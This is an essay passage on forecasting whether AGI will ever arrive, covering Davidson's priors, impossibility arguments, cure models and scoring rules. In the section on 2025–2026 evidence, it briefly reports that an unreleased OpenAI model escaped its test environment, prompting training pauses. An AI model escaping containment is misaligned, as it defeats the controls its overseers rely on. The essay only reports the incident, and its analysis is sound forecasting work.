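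Researchers build on earlier work, and AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson concedes this and discusses the objection further in his reply to a review by Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. His main defence is that the results depend on the inputs, not on the story about trials. To test this, he built a version of the model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. There, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly declines.

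For impossibility, the defence holds up well if AGI looks hard from the start. Suppose AGI requires ten achievements, each with a first-trial probability of 1/17, which gives roughly the same chance of AGI in the first century as the simple model with 1/300. A 20% weight on impossibility then rises to 22% by 2020 instead of 23%. The defence is weaker for someone who expected AGI early. If she moves her expectations from the first decades to later ones, the failures up to 2020 become much less surprising, and most of the update towards impossibility disappears.

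One of the report's academic reviewers also objected that the yearly chance of AGI may change for reasons outside research. A government might turn against AI, or one country might attack another to stop it from building AGI first. The reviewer doubted that anyone could list all such possibilities, and thought that a single probability hides how little confidence people should have in it. The reviewer preferred to keep the rival models separate and choose the action that limits regret, which is how much worse an action turns out than the best alternative would have.

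What someone does with a credence in "never" can depend on her decision rule. Suppose that preparing for AGI costs 1 unit and brings a benefit of 4 if AGI arrives. A forecaster gives equal weight to five models, four in which AGI never arrives and one in which it certainly does. The average benefit of preparing is 0.8, which is less than the cost, so if she goes by averages she does nothing. But doing nothing forgoes a net gain of 3 if the fifth model is right, whereas preparing wastes at most 1. If she wants to limit her largest regret, she will therefore prepare, even though she is 80% confident that AGI never arrives.

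In a footnote to *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson says he thinks AGI might need so many independent breakthroughs that a century of effort would almost certainly fail. Instead of modeling this possibility separately, he raises the weight on "AGI is impossible" to cover it. Some of that weight therefore represents cases where AGI is possible but very slow to arrive. This makes little difference to a forecast for 2036, but that weight would overstate his credence that AGI never arrives.

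### What the weight does to a forecast

In any of these models, the chance of AGI by a given date is the chance if AGI is possible, multiplied by the current credence that it is possible. Allowing for impossibility therefore cuts every forecast by the same proportion. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a starting weight of 20% on impossibility, the cut in 2020 is 23%. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%, the chance by 2100 falls from 18% to 14%, and the chance that it ever arrives falls from 100% to 77%. The difference would hardly matter to someone planning for the next decade, but the weight on impossibility is the only thing that keeps the chance of AGI ever arriving below 100%.

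Even the small effect on near dates may be overstated. Davidson points out that someone who estimates the chance of AGI in the first century directly, as he does, may already have allowed for impossibility. If they then add an explicit weight, they should raise the first-trial probability to keep the chance for the century the same. With a 20% weight, they would raise it from 1/300 to about 1/220, which gives a 4.0% chance of AGI by 2036, close to the original 4.2%.

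*Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's summary of the work, gives central estimates of 8% for AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). He gave impossibility a starting weight of 10% for the central and high estimates and 20% for the low ones. These figures are now of historical interest. He left out all evidence about how capable AI systems had become, and he calculated at the time that his 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. Current forecasts are much higher. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median chance of 80% that AGI will exist before 2100.

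Davidson says he chose the starting weights of 10% and 20% by intuition. He keeps them fairly small because most experts consider AGI feasible in principle and because human beings show that general intelligence can exist. He would give a much larger weight to the impossibility of turning lead into gold by alchemy, and would count failures from a much earlier date.

Wrinch and Jeffreys's argument shows only that the weight should be above zero, not how large it should be. In his later work on significance tests, Jeffreys usually gave the hypothesis under test a prior probability of one half, on the grounds that nothing was yet known for or against it. That reasoning fits "AGI is impossible" poorly, because the existence of human brains is evidence against that hypothesis.

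The years since 1956 have done little to settle what credence to give the claim that AGI will never arrive. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, forecasters who began with credences of 1%, 10% and 50% would be at about 1.2%, 12% and 55% after 70 failures. Only evidence about why AGI might never arrive could bring their views closer together.

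## Which hypotheses does "never" contain, and what evidence bears on each?

AGI could fail to arrive in several ways, and a credence in "never" is the sum of the credences in each. AGI may be impossible in principle. It may be possible in principle but intractable, meaning that it needs more computation than is feasible, or it may cost too much. It may be feasible, but a lasting prohibition, the collapse of industry or human extinction may stop anyone from building it. Or someone may build it, but the people applying the definition may never agree that it qualifies. Davidson's single weight on "AGI is impossible" covers impossibility and intractability but leaves out the possibilities that AGI is prevented or is built but never recognized.

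Whether AGI is impossible or intractable is already fixed, though nobody knows the answer, just as a patient's cure status is fixed after surgery. Whether AGI is too expensive is only partly fixed, because that also depends on how rich future societies are. Whether people will prevent AGI is still open, because facts about computation don't determine whether governments will ban it in 2060.

### Prevention as a competing event

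In statistics, a competing event is one that prevents the event being studied from happening. A cancer patient who dies in a car accident will never relapse, but her surgeon can't count her as cured.

Suppose a forecaster gives 5% credence to AGI being impossible or intractable. If it is feasible, it has a hazard of 5% a year. Whether or not it is feasible, there is also a 0.5% yearly hazard of something that would permanently prevent it. When two constant hazards compete, the chance that one strikes first is its share of their total. If AGI is feasible, prevention therefore comes first with probability 0.5/5.5, or 1/11, and her credence in "never" is

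0.05 + 0.95 × 1/11 = 13.6%

After 20 years without AGI, the usual updating formula raises her credence that AGI never arrives to 32% if she has learned nothing else. If she also sees that industry is intact and no ban is in force, the correct figure is about 20%.

| | At the start | After 20 years, knowing only that AGI has not arrived | After 20 years, also knowing that nothing has prevented it |
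|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible or intractable | 5.0% | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| Feasible, but something has already prevented it | 0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Feasible, but something will prevent it later | 8.6% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Total for "never" | 13.6% | 32.2% | 20.5% |

The 32% applies to someone who knows nothing about what happened during the 20 years. Anyone else can rule out the 13.6% in the middle row, and anyone alive to ask the question at least knows that humanity isn't extinct.

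In the last column, her credence in impossibility has more than doubled, but her credence in prevention has fallen slightly. If AGI is feasible and both hazards are constant, the chance that prevention comes before AGI stays at 1/11 however many quiet years pass. Quiet years raise her credence in "never" only by making her doubt that AGI is feasible. The prevention hazard doesn't affect that doubt here, because she thinks prevention is equally likely whether or not AGI is feasible. That assumption is reasonable for a pandemic but less so for a ban, since governments are more likely to ban something that seems about to work. If she added a 1% yearly hazard of a permanent ban that applied only if AGI was feasible, 20 quiet years would raise her credence in impossibility to 14.9% instead of 12.5%.

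Researchers often treat patients who die of other causes as censored, which suits the question of how many would relapse if nothing else killed them. The equivalent question for AGI is whether anyone would eventually build it if nothing stopped them. The forecaster puts that probability at 95%, but she puts the probability that AGI will arrive at 86.4%. Two people can therefore seem to disagree about "never" because they are answering different questions.

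### How much prevention is permanent?

The 0.5% is hard to justify from records, because no permanent prevention has happened yet. On a related question, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that the chance of avoiding derailment before 2043 is 70% for regulation, 90% for delays caused by AI itself, 70% for wars, 90% for pandemics and 95% for severe depressions. Multiplying these gives a 38% chance of avoiding all five, which implies a derailment rate of nearly 5% a year.

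These derailments only have to delay AGI past 2043, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI is likely to come eventually. If we guess that one derailment in ten would be permanent, the yearly hazard of permanent prevention is about 0.5%, as in the example.

A prohibition is rarely permanent on its own. If a ban has a 1% chance of lapsing each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but it is certain to lapse eventually. A ban can still contribute to "never" by delaying AGI until an irreversible event rules it out. If such an event has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, it has a one-in-three chance of happening before the ban lapses.

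Whether AGI counts as unaffordable also depends on the definition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require "transformative AGI" to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They give only a 16% chance that running it will cost less than $25 an hour by 2043, even if the necessary algorithms exist. A machine that could do any job for $10,000 an hour would not meet their definition, but it would count as AGI under one that ignores cost.

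### Gödel's theorem

The oldest of the well-known mathematical arguments against AGI starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that is true exactly if those axioms can't prove it. Since the axioms are consistent, they don't prove G, so G is true.

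The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this makes minds different from machines. The arithmetic that any given machine can prove corresponds to some set of axioms. A human mathematician can construct G for those axioms and see that it is true, but the machine can't prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and proposed that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate.

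Hilary Putnam had already given the standard reply in 1960. The mathematician knows only that G is true if the axioms are consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To know that G itself is true, she would have to know that the axioms are consistent, and nobody knows how to establish this for a system complicated enough to reproduce a human mathematician. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument shows at most that, if I am a machine, I can't find out which machine I am.

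Penrose tried to close this gap in his second book. Suppose I discover that I am a particular machine. I trust my own reasoning, so I conclude that the machine's axioms are consistent and that its G is true. But the machine can't prove G, which contradicts the supposition that I am that machine. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from assuming that I can be certain my reasoning is sound, which leads to a contradiction even if I am not a machine.

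The argument would have limited relevance to AGI even if it worked. Alan Turing pointed out in 1947 that theorems of this kind restrict only machines that never make mistakes, and human mathematicians make many. An AI system could also do virtually all cognitive work without proving its own Gödel sentence. Penrose allowed that people might build a thinking device if it used the same physics as the brain, so his view would rule out AGI only on ordinary computers.

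### Can anyone model a brain?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that the only way to engineer AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how they behave. Drawing on the theory of complex systems, they claim that nobody can build such a model of a complex system like the brain or the weather. They conclude that AGI will never be possible, and that even a machine with the general abilities of a crow will never be possible.

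Jonathan Simon's *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (2023) lists the seven features that the pair attribute to complex systems. Three of these are chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to large ones later, change over time in the system's parts and their functions, and a steady supply of energy that keeps the system from settling into equilibrium. Simon accepts that such systems are hard to model, but doubts that good enough approximations will always be out of reach.

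Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that AGI is impossible with current mathematics. To justify "never", they would have to prove that no other kind of mathematics could succeed. They anticipate this objection, replying that such mathematics would require a discovery more far-reaching than calculus and that nobody has proposed one. Their reply is a reason to expect a long wait, but it doesn't rule out such a discovery, since people did discover calculus.

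Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is weak because, as they accept, human brains exist and obey the laws of physics. The obstacle they describe therefore concerns whether we can model intelligence, not whether matter can produce it.

The premise that AGI requires emulation is also doubtful. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing its internal process in detail, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. An accounting program has to get the accounts right, but it doesn't have to calculate the way an accountant's brain does. Simon makes the related point that meteorologists may be unable to predict exactly where a particular hurricane will land, but they can build a model that behaves like hurricanes in general. Similarly, an AGI would need human-level intelligence but would not have to predict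 what any particular person will think next.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that an AGI would need accurate models of its surroundings because humans cope with a complex world. Simon answers with a dilemma. People prepare for hurricanes using imperfect computer models. If that counts as coping, imperfect models are enough for a machine too. If it doesn't, humans don't cope with a complex world, so an AGI doesn't have to either.

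Their argument does have testable consequences. Rapaport quotes them as saying that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and one section of their book argues that conversation machines "are doomed to fail". OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the book came out in 2022. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument unchanged in their second edition. They can still say that fluent conversation is not mastery of language, but then they need to specify a test of mastery that machines will keep failing.

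### Is AGI too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues assume, unlike Landgrebe and Smith, that human thought is a form of computation and that a machine could in principle reproduce it. They claim to prove that finding such a machine by learning from data is intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw error-free samples of situations and of how people behave in them. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. From her samples, she has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

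Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s contains those a person might show in that situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some power of 1/n. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success also shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n.

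The proof links Dr Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples from an unknown source and must say whether a short, efficient program predicts them perfectly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient method, anyone could solve Perfect-vs-Chance by running it on the samples and testing the resulting program on new ones. If that program beat chance, the samples were predictable. Since nobody can solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia has no efficient method.

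They infer that her task requires astronomical resources for situations of real-world complexity, and that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like until someone tests it carefully.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in the proof. Dr Ingenia's samples are supposed to come from human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works on samples from any source a computer can efficiently imitate. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method can learn every such source, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is one highly structured source, and an efficient method might learn it while failing on others.

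Guerzhoy shows that, by the same proof, learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, would be intractable, yet computers have classified them well since 2012. Even learning to tell bright images from dark ones would be intractable.

To repair the proof, someone would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour. They would also have to account for inductive biases, the assumptions built into a learning method that make some patterns easier to find. Image-recognition networks, for example, have biases that suit natural images. Finding some human behaviour that is hard to learn would not be enough, because some of that behaviour is no obstacle to AGI. For example, no program can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, and AGI would not need to.

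Guerzhoy says researchers may never find the right inductive biases, and he doesn't claim that AGI is feasible, so intractability remains possible but unproven. Even a repaired proof would be about imitating human behaviour, which AGI may not require. Chess programs became stronger than any human without playing like humans. A program can also improve at mathematics by having a computer check its proofs, which gives it information that no sample of human behaviour contains.

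### A 5% credence in a theorem

If the impossibility of AGI is a mathematical theorem, a 5% credence in it seems to break the rules of probability, which give every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0. A perfectly coherent forecaster would know every theorem, which philosophers call logical omniscience, so she could be 5% confident of rain but not of a mathematical claim.

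Real people are often uncertain about mathematics. Leonard Savage gave the example of someone who has to bet on a distant digit of π. If she hasn't calculated it, a credence of 10% that it is a 7 seems right, even though mathematics determines the digit.

Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that a person's credences should be consistent with the logic she knows, not with all the logic there is. Something is possible for her if she doesn't know that it is false. She may know the premises of a proof without having put them together, and her credence can change when she combines them, even if she learns nothing new about the world. However, someone who has done the calculation can win money from her with certainty, so de Finetti's protection against sure losses extends only as far as her own knowledge of logic.

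Daniel Garber suggested another approach in 1983. He kept the usual rules but treated a statement such as "T implies E" as a basic sentence with no internal structure, so that a person can give it any credence. The main constraint is that someone who accepts both T and "T implies E" must accept E. Garber wanted to explain how Einstein could gain confidence in general relativity by learning that it implied a fact about Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known for decades.

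Papers about logic can give a forecaster good reason to change her credence that AGI is intractable. Suppose she reads van Rooij and colleagues and gives a 20% credence to the claim that Hirahara's result implies intractability. If it doesn't, she has a 3% credence in intractability for other reasons, so her total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 22%. She then reads Guerzhoy and cuts the 20% to 2%, which lowers her total to about 5%.

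Unsuccessful attempts to prove that AGI is impossible are also weak evidence that it is possible. Suppose that if AGI is impossible, a proof exists and each serious attempt has a 10% chance of finding it. After three independent failures, a 5% credence in impossibility should fall to 3.7%. Years without a proof therefore counteract the increase in this credence from years without AGI.

Much of the 5% is ordinary uncertainty. Landgrebe and Smith's premise that AGI requires brain emulation is an engineering claim, and mathematicians can't prove theorems about human behaviour until someone defines it mathematically. Believers in AGI can also settle the question by building one, while sceptics would need a proof that it is impossible.

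### Would anyone recognise it?

Building a system settles whether AGI has arrived only if people agree that the system is AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had been reached. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

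Earlier in the year, Huang had used a very modest definition of AGI. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he meant an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building Nvidia. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that people who claim AGI is here have moved the threshold from its original meaning, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, to high scores on benchmarks.

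*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues, under its own formal assumptions, that no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it meets a given definition of AGI. People could still test a particular AI system if they agreed on a definition. Similarly, programmers often know whether a particular program will eventually stop running, even though no procedure can decide this for every program. AGI Society mentions one attempt at such a test, by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who listed ten tasks and said in advance that completing eight would be strong evidence of AGI.

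The possibility that nobody will recognise AGI also limits what a forecaster can learn from waiting. Suppose, leaving prevention aside, that she gives 5% to impossibility and, if AGI is feasible, a 10% chance that people build it but never agree that they have. After a very long wait without a recognised AGI, the only remaining explanations are that AGI is impossible, which had a prior probability of 5%, and that people built it but nobody recognised it, which had 9.5%. Her credence in impossibility therefore cannot exceed 5/14.5, or about 34%, however long she waits. If people make the opposite error and recognise AGI too readily, a ticket on "AGI arrives" pays out although AGI has not arrived.

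### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

If training pauses are twice as likely in worlds where AGI is ultimately prevented as in worlds where it arrives, observing them gives a likelihood ratio of 2 and so doubles the odds of prevention relative to arrival. The ratios below are illustrative judgements, and each is relative to the hypothesis that AGI arrives and people recognise it.

AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. OpenAI also reports scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that ARC-AGI-3 uses closed, predictable puzzle environments, and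 the benchmark's organisers say that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

These results count against impossibility if they are less probable when AGI is impossible than when it is possible. Someone who thought that computers could never match human insight had little reason to expect such scores in mathematics, so a ratio of 1/3 seems reasonable. Van Rooij and colleagues say that their theorem would lead us to expect impressive systems, since the errors show up only under rigorous testing. But if a hypothesis fits both impressive and unimpressive systems, each is less probable under it, so the ratio for intractability might be 1/2. The forecaster should apply each ratio once, not once per benchmark, because the scores come from the same model.

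Faster progress also leaves less time for prevention. If the scores lead her to raise the yearly hazard of AGI by a third, from 5% to 6.7%, the odds that prevention comes first fall by a quarter.

**Pauses and calls for slower development.** OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused again in September. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the second pause lasted 11 days, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted with tighter security and no internet access. By December, OpenAI was expanding access to its Astra models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

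Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued. Amodei also called for a federal law that would let a regulator block the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become, but these limits would still allow AGI.

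Pauses this short have almost no direct effect on the chance that a feasible AGI never arrives. With a 0.5% yearly hazard of permanent prevention, a six-week halt to all AGI research would raise that chance by about 0.05 percentage points, and a ten-year halt would raise it from 9.1% to 13.5%. The calls for legislation matter more, as a sign of what governments may eventually do. But both of OpenAI's pauses ended, and nobody has proposed a permanent ban in these statements, so a ratio of 2 in favour of prevention is probably generous.

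**Disputes over whether AGI is here.** If people will never agree that a system is AGI, disputes like the one over Astra are almost certain. But they are also likely if people will agree in a few years, so the ratio might again be 2.

To combine the ratios, suppose that at the start of 2025 the forecaster had split her 5% into 2% for impossibility and 3% for intractability, and had moved two percentage points from arrival to the hypothesis that AGI arrives but nobody recognises it.

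| Hypothesis | Credence before | Benchmark gains | Pauses and calls | Disputes | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | 2% | × 1/3 | × 1 | × 1 | 0.6% |
| Intractable or unaffordable | 3% | × 1/2 | × 1 | × 1 | 1.4% |
| Feasible but permanently prevented | 8.6% | × 3/4 | × 2 | × 1 | 12.5% |
| Built but never recognised | 2% | × 1 | × 1 | × 2 | 3.9% |
| Arrives and is recognised | 84.4% | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | 81.6% |

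Her credence in impossibility and intractability falls from 5% to about 2%, but her total for "never" rises from 15.6% to 18.4%. The rise depends on the ratio for pauses. If she thinks short, voluntary pauses are just as likely in a world that ends up with AGI, that ratio is 1, and the same two years lower her credence in "never" to 13%.

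## Can a forecast of "never" be told apart from a forecast of "very late"?

Suppose two people make a forecast at the end of 2026. Nora puts 20% on AGI never arriving and otherwise expects it at a constant hazard of 3% a year. Lars is certain that it will arrive but thinks it may take very long. Their probabilities that AGI has not arrived after t years are

Nora: S(t) = 0.2 + 0.8e^(−0.03t)

Lars: S(t) = 29.8 / (29.8 + t)

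Lars's curve has the same shape as Davidson's model with one virtual success. It follows from assuming that the yearly hazard is constant but unknown, and giving it an exponential prior with a mean of about 3.4%.

| End of | Nora: AGI has not arrived | Lars: AGI has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 79% | 75% |
| 2046 | 64% | 60% |
| 2066 | 44% | 43% |
| 2100 | 29% | 29% |
| 2226 | 20% | 13% |
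| 2526 | 20% | 6% |
| 3026 | 20% | 3% |

Until 2100 the two curves stay within five percentage points of each other, so the events of this century can hardly show which is right. Lars gives AGI arriving in 2027 about 1.4 times the probability that Nora does, and she gives it arriving in the early 2060s about 1.2 times the probability that he does. They give almost exactly the same probability to AGI not arriving by the end of 2100. Whatever happens, a reader who starts out undecided between them will therefore end the century with a credence between 42% and 54% in Nora's curve.

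A population would make the two forecasts easier to tell apart. If Nora's curve described a large group of independent cases, following about 380 of them for 74 years would, on average, be enough to favour her curve over Lars's by 20 to 1. But that evidence would come from small differences in the curves' shapes before 2100. A third forecaster could copy Nora's curve exactly up to 2100 and then assume a hazard of 1% a year for ever, which makes AGI certain to arrive eventually. No number of cases followed only to 2100 could distinguish his forecast from Nora's.

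Mudunkotuwa and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a cure model can be identifiable. In the first, different values of the cure fraction and the latency distribution always give different curves over an endless period. In the second, the data researchers can collect are enough to determine those values, which requires sufficient follow-up. Nora's forecast differs from the third forecaster's over an endless period, but nobody has data covering an endless period.

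Statisticians can make the same mistake with real patients. In *Non-parametric cure models through extreme-value tail estimation*, Beirlant, Bladt and Van Keilegom (2025) warn that a researcher who ignores the cured will estimate far too heavy a tail, meaning too many very late events. In effect, that researcher fits a curve like Lars's to a population like Nora's. Beirlant and colleagues point out that only the latest observations can separate immunity from lateness. They estimate both together, using assumptions about the tail's general form to make up for what the data lack.

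### Questions that can only end one way

AGI's arrival would refute "never", but no wait can confirm it, so the question "Will AGI ever arrive?" can only resolve as "yes".

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a milder form of this problem. Researchers often test AI forecasting systems on past questions whose answers they already know. If someone in 2035 already knows whether humans will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be "yes", because nobody could confirm a "no" until 2040. In one published set of test questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the time of the test. A question about whether something will ever happen can't meet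 this standard in any year, because a "no" could never be confirmed.

This distorts track records. If Nora applies her curve to 100 unrelated inventions and has the frequencies exactly right, about 71 will have arrived by 2100. A rival who said all 100 were certain to arrive eventually will have a perfect record on those 71, while Nora, who gave each an 80% chance of ever arriving, will look too doubtful. The 20 inventions he is wrong about never enter the record, because they never arrive. Arbesman and Courtland made the same error when they left out unsolved conjectures.

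A deadline removes the bias but also the disagreement. Nora and Lars would both pay 71 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AGI arrives by the end of 2100, so they would get the same score on that question under any scoring rule. They disagree about a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI has not arrived by the end of 3026, which is worth 20 cents to Nora and 3 cents to Lars before discounting for the delay in payment. But at an interest rate of 1% a year, a dollar due in 3026 is worth less than a hundredth of a cent today.

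Forecasting sites face the same difficulty when they ask for a date. Metaculus, one of the largest, advises question writers to leave the end of the range open if there is even a small chance that the answer lies outside it. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has a single box for "never" and every date after 2199. In August 2025, the community forecast had a median date of July 2032 and put 1.4% in that box, so the community's credence in "never" was at most 1.4%. Nora would put 20% in the box and Lars 15%. The question is due to resolve on 24 December 2199, and if AGI has not arrived by then, the site will have no reason to score forecasts of "never" and 2300 differently.

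Doctors can't observe "never" either, so they often assume that anyone who goes longer than a chosen time without the event is cured. *Bayesian Causal Machine Learning for Cure Models* (2026) makes this assumption. If forecasters used a threshold of 200 years for AGI, Lars would have to report a 13% chance of "never", even though he is certain that AGI will arrive.

Another rule, which Silva-Resende and colleagues attribute to Boussari and colleagues (2018), sets the time of cure at the point when a surviving patient has a 95% probability of belonging to the cured group. Nora's credence in "never" would reach 95% in 2171, while Lars's would still be zero after the same years without AGI.

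### Would a cleverer score help?

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error and the logarithmic score are both proper. Metaculus uses the logarithmic score for questions about dates, and according to its *Scores FAQ*, this score depends on the probability density the forecaster placed on the correct answer.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that proper scoring rules cannot reliably separate a correct forecast from one whose tail is too heavy. If heavier-tailed forecasts are allowed, then for any correct forecast and any proper scoring rule, some wrong forecast with a heavier tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to the correct forecast's. The proof builds the wrong forecast by mixing a small share of a heavier-tailed distribution into the correct one.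 As that share shrinks, the loss in expected score shrinks to zero, but the far tail keeps the heavier shape.

Suppose the correct forecast is a constant 3% yearly hazard with no chance of "never", and someone mixes in Lars's curve with a 1% weight. The correct forecast puts the chance of waiting more than a thousand years at about one in ten trillion. The mixed forecast puts it at about three in ten thousand, which is some three billion times as high. Yet the mixed forecast's logarithmic score is at most 0.01 worse, whenever AGI arrives. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) restates the result and finds no gain in using proper scoring rules to decide whether a forecast captures the tail's behaviour. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

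Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem concerns quantities that always take some finite value, such as rainfall or a financial loss, so it doesn't cover a probability placed on "never". If anyone could observe "never", squared error would easily separate Nora from Lars. If her 20% were correct, his average squared error with a forecast of 0% would be 0.04 higher than hers. The difficulty in checking "never" is that nobody sees the outcome, while the shape of a late tail is hard to check because forecasts with very different tails can get almost the same average score.

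### What could settle it sooner

An accepted proof that AGI is impossible would settle the question without waiting. Logicians have done something similar for three of the Erdős problems. The proof would have to use the definition of AGI the forecasters had agreed on, and it couldn't rest on an unproved assumption, as the argument of van Rooij and colleagues does. Lars would also have to abandon his model, since updating can't raise the zero probability he gives to "never".

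For some conditions, a test can confirm that a particular patient is cured. This is a closer equivalent than the rule of thumb by which doctors often call a cancer patient cured after five years. *A Finite-Horizon Mixture Cure Model with Application to Online Flea Market Data* (Komiyama, Matsuda and Ishihara, 2026) cites Safari and colleagues (2023), who showed that including patients confirmed as cured makes the estimates more precise.

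It is harder to confirm that AGI has been permanently prevented than that it is impossible, because a government can lift a ban it called permanent and a ruined industry can recover. Human extinction would come closest to settling the question, but nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that AGI never arrives.

Nora and Lars could also bet on her reasons. If her 20% rests on a claim that machines can't master some kind of reasoning, she can name a task that she expects them still to fail in 2040. Losing that bet would remove one of her grounds for thinking that AGI will never arrive, though it would not prove that AGI will arrive. They would know the result in 14 years rather than a thousand.

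### Replacing "ever" with "by time c"

Komiyama and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the question. They choose a deadline c and divide the population into units that have the event before c and units that don't. If π_c is the share without the event by then (they use π for the opposite share), the model is

S(t) = π_c + (1 − π_c) S_c(t), for t before c

S_c(t) is the probability that a unit has not had the event by time t, given that it will have it before c. It falls to zero at c, whereas the latency distribution in the usual model may approach zero without ever reaching it. The group without the event by c includes both units that will have it later and units that never will, and the model requires no assumption about the mix. Defining the groups by c also makes units easier to classify. If c is five years, a patient who is still well after ten certainly belongs to the group without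 the event by c, whether or not she is cured.

The first set of simulations tested whether the method recovers the right answer when its assumptions hold. Each setting had 500 datasets of 500 or 1,000 units, with a deadline of 10 and an event share of about 70% or 30%. Every unit that missed the deadline had the event afterwards, on average 20 time units later, so nobody was permanently immune. The 95% intervals contained the true coefficients 93% to 97% of the time, and the errors generally shrank with larger samples. Because the data came from the model itself, the test shows that the estimation works but not that the model suits real populations.

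The second set shows why the deadline matters. Half of 1,000 units, on average, have some feature, such as having received a treatment. With the feature, 50% eventually have the event, at a hazard of 7. Without it, 80% eventually do, but at a hazard of only 0.4. The chance of the event by each deadline follows from those figures:

| Deadline c | With the feature | Without the feature |
|---|---|---|
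| 0.5 | 48% | 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 26% |
| 2 | 50% | 44% |
| 5 | 50% | 69% |
| No deadline | 50% | 80% |

Komiyama and colleagues studied a feature that makes the event more likely to happen by deadlines before about 2.5 and less likely to happen by later ones. When they fitted the usual cure model, the feature's coefficient for whether the event happens was negative, which is right for "ever" but wrong for short deadlines. When they fitted their own model with deadlines from 0.1 to 6.1, the coefficient changed from positive to negative as the deadline moved later.

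The usual model correctly estimated what it was meant to estimate. An analyst could combine its two parts, whether the event happens and when, to get the right chance for any deadline, as the table does. The mistake is using the coefficient for "ever" to decide something about next month.

The same reversal could occur with AGI. A reckless race between laboratories might make AGI by 2035 more likely but also raise the chance of a disaster that leads governments to stop AGI development permanently. Whether the race makes AGI more likely would then depend on the deadline being considered.

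### Selling T-shirts

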